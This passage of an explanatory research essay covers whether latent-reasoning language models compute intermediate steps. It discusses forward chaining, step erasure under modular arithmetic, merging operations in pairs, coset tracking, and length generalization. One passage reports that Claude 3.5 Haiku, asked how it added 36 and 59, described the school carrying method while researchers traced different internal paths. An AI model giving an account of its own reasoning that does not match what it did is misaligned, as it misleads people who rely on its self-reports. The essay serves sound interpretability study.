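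### Searching without a reference

Dilgren and Wiegreffe use a method called forward chaining, which needs no reference solution. Part of the method is editing the question to test whether a value depends on the right inputs. They illustrate it with CODI on Llama, using a question in which Ali has won 22 medals for counting and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the answer is (22 + 17) × 10 = 390.

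For each latent vector, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a possible step. At Latent 2, this is 17. It then lists every calculation with two or three available numbers that gives 17. The available numbers are those in the question, the top numbers at earlier vectors, and the other high-ranked numbers at one earlier vector. Here the list has two entries, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. To choose between them, the method edits the question and checks the number at Latent 2:

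| Change to the question | Number at Latent 2 | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 17 | 7 |

Each candidate gets three such tests, on numbers that appear in it. The calculation 5 + 22 − 10 passes one, while 22 − 5 passes all three. Finally, the method works backwards from the model's answer, linking each step to the earlier steps that supply its numbers. This gives 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39, 39 × 10 = 390. The last step passed only two of its three tests, so the solution passes if each step must pass at least one or two tests but fails if each must pass all three. Dilgren and Wiegreffe varied this requirement because a model can make a mistake on an edited question. With 21 medals instead of 22, for example, CODI answered 367 instead of 370.

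For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 93 percent of correct answers had a complete solution that passed when each step needed one success. The share fell to 84 percent when each step needed two successes and 67 percent when each needed three. The 93 percent figure is the least reliable because the method tries candidate calculations until one passes, and there will often be many candidates. With 15 numbers available, more than 40,000 calculations can be written using three of them. If the method had tried 5 + 22 − 10 first and required only one success, it would have accepted the wrong step.

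Solutions passed up to 62 percentage points less often when this model answered wrongly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. The wrong answers may also come from longer problems, where more steps have to pass. If each step passes 90 percent of the time, a two-step solution passes 81 percent of the time and a five-step solution 59 percent. A model that can't solve a problem reliably may also make a different mistake when a number changes, and the step then fails its test even if the method identified it correctly.

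The share of solutions that passed was up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model, built on Llama, than for the smaller one, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points. The larger Coconut may reason in steps just as much but do more of its work while it reads the question, a stage that forward chaining doesn't cover. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the latent vectors with averages over other problems, the larger Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell by only 5.8 points, compared with 25 to 31.5 points for the other three models.

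The method works only on certain problems, which is why Dilgren and Wiegreffe used just 460. Every number has to be a single token and distinct from the others, so it is clear which one to change. The expression 12 × 15 − 12 × 5 fails because it contains 12 twice. Each step must also depend on some number in the question, which rules out, for example, adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Logic puzzles don't qualify if the result of every step is "true" or "false", since many steps then have the same result. The model also has to carry out the same step at the same vector after the question changes. Coconut and CODI do this fairly consistently, but other models may not.

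Where the method applies, passing it is stronger evidence than matching a reference, because a 17 that appeared by chance would be unlikely to change to 18 and 16 in the right cases. The test can also reveal a solution that nobody listed, including a mistaken one. If 12 × 15 − 12 × 5 became 12 × 16 − 12 × 5, a model that follows the reference should show 192 in place of 180, and one that factors out the 12 should show 11 in place of 10.

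Since the edits change the answer too, passing still doesn't show that the model uses the steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The medal problem even gives some reason to doubt that CODI uses them. The highest-ranked number at Latent 1 was already 39, one vector before the 17 that is supposed to lead to it. The method found no calculation that gave 39 there, so it left this 39 out of the solution. But when Ali's medals went from 22 to 23, the number at Latent 1 became 41, the correct new sum. CODI may therefore have worked out both 17 and 39 while reading the question. Replacing the 17 at Latent 2 with a number from another problem would show whether the later 39 and the answer depend on it.

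## Allowing for computations that lack the reference's steps

Adding more reference solutions helps only if the model computes intermediate values that someone would write down. But a model can skip steps that don't affect the answer, or combine operations before applying them to any number. Either method can give correct answers while leaving almost no intermediate values to find.

### When later steps erase earlier ones

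*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines what happens to the intermediate values as problems get longer. Liang and Pan trained small CODI models, with three layers and six latent vectors, on chains of multiplications. The model reads a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each from 1 to 49. The first state is s₁ = x₁, and each later state is

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 7, 9 and 4, the second state is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which becomes 14, and the third is 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which becomes 7. This is a two-hop problem because it takes two multiplications, and its only intermediate value is 14.

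In two-hop problems, the intermediate value is readable throughout the latent vectors, and the answer depends on it. Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same last number but different intermediate values, and moved activations from one problem to the other. The model then gave the source problem's answer in 90 percent of cases when the activation came from the marker just before the latent vectors, and in 80 and 72 percent when it came from the first and second latent vectors. When the researchers changed the last number and then restored the original latent vectors, the original answer never came back. Evidently, the latent vectors held the intermediate value rather than the finished answer, and the model brought in the last number only at the position where it answers.

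At three hops, both intermediate values were readable in most training runs. From four hops on, only the last value, or sometimes the last two, could be read, even at 31 hops, where the encoding count would be 1 or 2 of 30. The same readouts had found the values in shorter problems, so a low detection rate is a less likely explanation, though a model might store values differently in longer problems. The earlier numbers still had some influence. When Liang and Pan changed one of them and restored the original latent vectors, the model recovered some of its correct answers.

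Their explanation is that many multiplications erase information. Suppose that x_t is 10. If the previous state was 3, the new one is 31. If it was 8, 13, 18 or any other number up to 48 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, the new state is also 31. Only the previous state's remainder modulo 5 matters, so a model that has read the whole question could do the earlier steps with the numbers 0 to 4 and never form the reference's values. Later multiplications can erase the rest. If the next number is 5, the result is

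(10s + 1) × 5 + 1 = 50s + 6

which is 6 whatever s was, so the model can ignore everything before the 10. When the numbers are random, 59 percent of them erase something, and on average the answer depends on only about the last ten.

With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier erases anything, because different states always lead to different results. Every earlier number continues to matter. In these problems, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable, and accuracy fell sharply. The table shows accuracy on lists of up to 32 numbers, with the share of multipliers that erase something:

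| Modulus | Factors | Multipliers that erase something | CODI | Model that writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | prime | 0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 47 | prime | 0% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 13% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 51% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 59% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 45 | 3 × 3 × 5 | 45% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 66% | 91.1% | 100% |

Moduli that aren't prime also differ in difficulty. With a modulus of 46, half of the multipliers erase something, but nearly all of those erase only whether the state was odd or even. Only a multiplier of 23 erases the rest, so the problem is almost as hard as one with a prime modulus. CODI does best where all the modulus's factors are small, as the explanation predicts.

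A low count can therefore mean either that the model compressed the problem or that its reasoning broke down. At 31 hops, the count is almost the same for both moduli, 1 or 2 of 30 with modulus 50 and 0 of 30 with modulus 41. The accuracies differ much more, at 44 and 8.7 percent. If the test had equally many lists of each length, a model that solved only lists of one or two numbers and guessed the rest would score 8.5 percent with modulus 41. CODI's score is what we would expect from a model that can't solve the longer problems.

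But an accuracy of 44 percent isn't clear evidence of successful compression either. If the answer depends on ten numbers on average, erasure alone doesn't explain why only one or two intermediate values are visible. The model may process the other steps in a form that the readouts don't detect, or it may fail when many numbers matter. A researcher could find out by grouping the problems by how many of their last numbers affect the answer. If accuracy is high when only two or three matter and close to guessing when ten do, the model is doing a short calculation rather than compressing a long one.

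Liang and Pan also tested the explanation without arithmetic by replacing the multiplications with eight fixed look-up tables that each map any of 50 states to another. Some tables merged states and others kept them all distinct. On problems with seven or nine steps, the last intermediate value was readable if some tables merged states, but not if none did. On five-step problems where every table merged states, the model could still show the full sequence. This suggests that the model doesn't drop steps merely because it can, and that the problem's difficulty also matters.

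One of their comparison models had no latent vectors and was trained only on questions and answers. In a three-layer version, all the intermediate values of a five-hop problem were readable, each at the next number in the question. On the longer test with modulus 50, a model of this kind scored only 26 percent, so having more readable steps did not go with higher accuracy. The fourth intermediate value takes four multiplications, but the three-layer version has fewer layers than that, so either some layer did more than one multiplication or the model didn't do them one after another.

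### Combining operations in pairs

A model can work on later operations before it knows the current state. Suppose that one update turns s into a₁s + b₁ and the next turns s into a₂s + b₂. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) gives the rule for merging them into a single update:

s → a₂a₁s + a₂b₁ + b₂

Take a problem of the same kind as before, with modulus 50, a starting state of 5 and the eight multipliers 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 3, 6 and 7. Someone working step by step would go through 16, 13, 27, 44, 27, 32 and 43 to reach the answer, 2. A model that merges neighbouring operations instead would hold these functions:

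| Round | Functions |
|---|---|
| Start | 3s + 1, 7s + 1, 2s + 1, 9s + 1, 4s + 1, 3s + 1, 6s + 1, 7s + 1 |
| 1 | 21s + 8, 18s + 10, 12s + 4, 42s + 8 |
| 2 | 28s + 4, 4s + 26 |
| 3 | 12s + 42 |

It then puts in the starting state and gets 12 × 5 + 42 = 102, which becomes 2. Each round halves the number of functions, so n operations take about log₂(n) rounds, which is three for eight operations and ten for a thousand. Every multiplier contributes to the answer, but none of the seven intermediate values appears, so a perfect readout would detect 0 of 7.

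Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that transformers can use this method for any system with a finite number of states. The number of layers they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, and for some systems it doesn't grow at all. For example, a single layer can find out whether a list contains an even number of ones by adding them all up at once and checking whether the total is even.

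They also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 operations. For every system, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 percent of states right in new sequences. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they could not have memorised the answers. A 16-layer model also could not have done 100 operations one per layer. But Liu and colleagues don't say that the models merged operations in pairs, because they examined the inner workings of only a few models.

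Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the method itself. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the order of the objects after each one. An encoding count would be useless here, because the model has to output every order. The layer where an order first becomes readable is more informative:

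| Method | Layer where the order after t rearrangements becomes readable |
|---|---|
| One rearrangement after another | About layer t |
| All at once | The same early layer for every t |
| Merging in pairs | About layer log₂(t) |
| Parity first, then merging | Parity in an early layer, the full order at about log₂(t) |

Parity is whether producing an order takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Knowing it rules out half of the possible orders, and a model can compute it quickly.

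Some models matched the third pattern and others the fourth. Activation patching divided the models the same way the probes did, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked through the rearrangements one after another. Most of their tests used a 12-layer Pythia model, which couldn't do 100 rearrangements at one per layer, so the result is weak evidence of what such a model would do with five. They also warn that although an algorithm must produce its pattern, other algorithms might produce the same one. Sometimes only the order of the training examples determined which method a model learned, so two models trained on the same data could learn different methods.

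### Tracking a class of states

A model may also track only part of the state. Three cards, A, B and C, can be in six orders, which fall into two classes, one with ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other with ACB, BAC and CBA. Swapping the cards in any two positions always moves the order to the other class. A model could therefore track the class without computing the order. If it then guessed at random among the three orders in that class, it would be right a third of the time.

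Such classes are called cosets. A set of rearrangements defines cosets if it contains the reverse of each member and the result of doing any two in succession. Two orders belong to the same coset if a rearrangement in the set turns one into the other. For the two classes above, the set consists of the rotations, such as turning ABC into BCA, and the rearrangement that changes nothing.

Another set contains only the exchange of cards B and C, wherever they lie, and the rearrangement that changes nothing. It gives three classes of two orders each, one for each position of card A. A model can update the class one step at a time, because A's position and the next swap determine where A goes. But it can't merge two swaps using only what each does to the card in position 1. If the first swap moves A from position 1 to position 2, A's final position depends on what the second does to the card in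 position 2. Merging works with the odd and even classes, because two changes of class always cancel out.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found both kinds of class in trained networks. One transformer tracked four objects through rearrangements that can produce 12 orders, which form three cosets of four. Between the 17th and 100th rearrangements, it identified the right coset 99.96 percent of the time but the exact order only 24.98 percent. Within the coset, it gave the four orders almost equal probability. Probes of its activations also identified the coset but did little better than chance at telling apart the four orders within it.

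This model computed the class at almost every step, but beyond the early part of the sequence it hardly ever computed the exact order. An encoding count would therefore be badly misleading. If the search counted only the top entry of the model's output, it would find about 25 percent of the orders, which would suggest that the model had computed every fourth step. If it counted the top four entries, it would find nearly all of the orders.

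All the cosets that Zhang and Li found in standard transformers were mergeable. Recurrent networks, which update a single stored state after each input, also tracked non-mergeable ones at some stages. This fits the idea that transformers combine operations while recurrent networks work step by step. But in many of the transformers, shuffling the earlier rearrangements hardly changed the later predictions, so these models may have been counting types of rearrangement instead of merging them in sequence. The difference between architectures isn't absolute either, since a transformer with an added feedback loop also tracked a non-mergeable class at one stage.

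Zhang and Li also showed that the class affects the recurrent networks' output. The networks tracked five objects through 60 possible orders, and at the stage tested they distinguished only 20 classes of three orders each. When a few directions of the stored state were transplanted from one sequence to another, 90 to 99.9 percent of the next 50 predictions followed the transplanted class. A reference solution that uses only exact orders would not include these classes, although the network was updating the class at every step.

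### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can use an unfamiliar method even for a single sum. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to give an estimate near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They found the same two paths at work in that conversation as when the model was given only the sum. A model learns to explain addition from people's explanations, but training can give it any method of adding that makes its predictions accurate, so its account is a poor source for a reference solution. Someone relying on that account would search for a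 15 and a carried 1, and the paths the researchers describe contain neither.

The last-digit path also affects the output outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

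Whether such a calculation looks stepwise depends on the size of the reference's steps. If the reference treats 36 + 59 = 95 as one step of a longer problem, the two paths don't affect the count. When Claude computed (4 + 5) × 3, its features for "4 + 5" helped produce a 9 that the multiplication then used. The model therefore followed the reference from one operation to the next, even if it did each one in its own way. A reference with a separate step for each digit would describe the same model much less accurately.

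### Reasoning or shortcut

When the reference consists of running states, merging operations in pairs is a shortcut in the sense of a route that doesn't use the intermediate values. Liu and colleagues instead use "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of operations. They call such solutions "perfectly valid ways to represent recurrent computations", unlike the misleading correlations that other researchers call shortcuts.

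These methods can reasonably be called reasoning, because the merged functions are intermediate results, each follows from the ones before, and the answer depends on all of them. Unlike a memorised association, the methods still give the right answer after a change to one multiplier in the middle of the problem. People also reason this way, as when they replace a 20 percent increase followed by a 10 percent discount with a single multiplication by 1.08.

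Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) support the opposite view in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They trained transformers and recurrent networks to add lists of numbers modulo m. Training on one list length hardly helped the transformers with other lengths, and sometimes made them worse, so they seemed to learn a separate solution for each length. The recurrent networks learned one update and reused it. On this view, anyone who understands a rule can apply it one more time, so a model that can't has learned only how to handle certain inputs.

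Longer problems are the obvious test. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained models to follow five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. One was a standard transformer with seven layers, and the other applied a single layer repeatedly, once for each swap in the problem:

| Swaps | Seven separate layers | One repeated layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 100% | 100% |
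| 11–19 | 28.1% | 90.6% |
| 20–40 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 40–80 | About 0% | About 0% |

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which each token's calculation starts from the final state of the previous token's calculation. This design reached 97 percent accuracy on sequences eight times as long as those in training, while a standard transformer got less than 1 percent. The standard models that Li and colleagues trained also failed beyond about the length of their training sequences.

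These results support the second view, but a model can fail on longer problems even if it reasons in steps. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains, a model that updates its state layer by layer runs out of layers. A 12-layer model that did one operation per layer would follow the reference exactly for 12 operations and fail at the 13th. Merging operations in pairs could in principle handle 4,096 of them with the same depth. Repeating a layer isn't enough to ensure success on longer problems. When Jung and colleagues gave their repeated-layer model a standard numbering of positions, its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18.0 percent.

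Unfamiliar inputs of the usual length are a fairer test, because they need no extra layers. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could determine if a list of zeros and ones contained an even number of ones. In training, about half of the digits were ones. The transformers made more mistakes as the share of ones moved further from that level, and they did worst on numbers of ones that had been rare in training. A recurrent network made no mistakes. The transformers probably counted the ones correctly but had learned which numbers are even only for those they had seen often.

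If so, the method was part calculation and part memorised table, and neither "reasoning" nor "shortcut" describes all of it. The same is true of 36 + 59, where the model has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most people have. Knowing which part is memorised is more useful in practice than choosing between these labels, because the memorised part is where the model will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

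A researcher can also test directly whether a model merges operations by using the merged functions as the reference. In the example with eight multipliers, the first four merge into 28s + 4. Suppose another problem starts from 6 instead of 5, and its first four multipliers are 3, 3, 7 and 7, which merge into 41s + 4. Its state after four operations is 0. The researcher copies the activation that should hold the result of these four operations into the original problem, where the answer was 2. If the activation holds a state, the model continues from 0 and answers 26. If it holds the merged function, the model applies 41s + 4 to the original starting number, 5, and answers 12.
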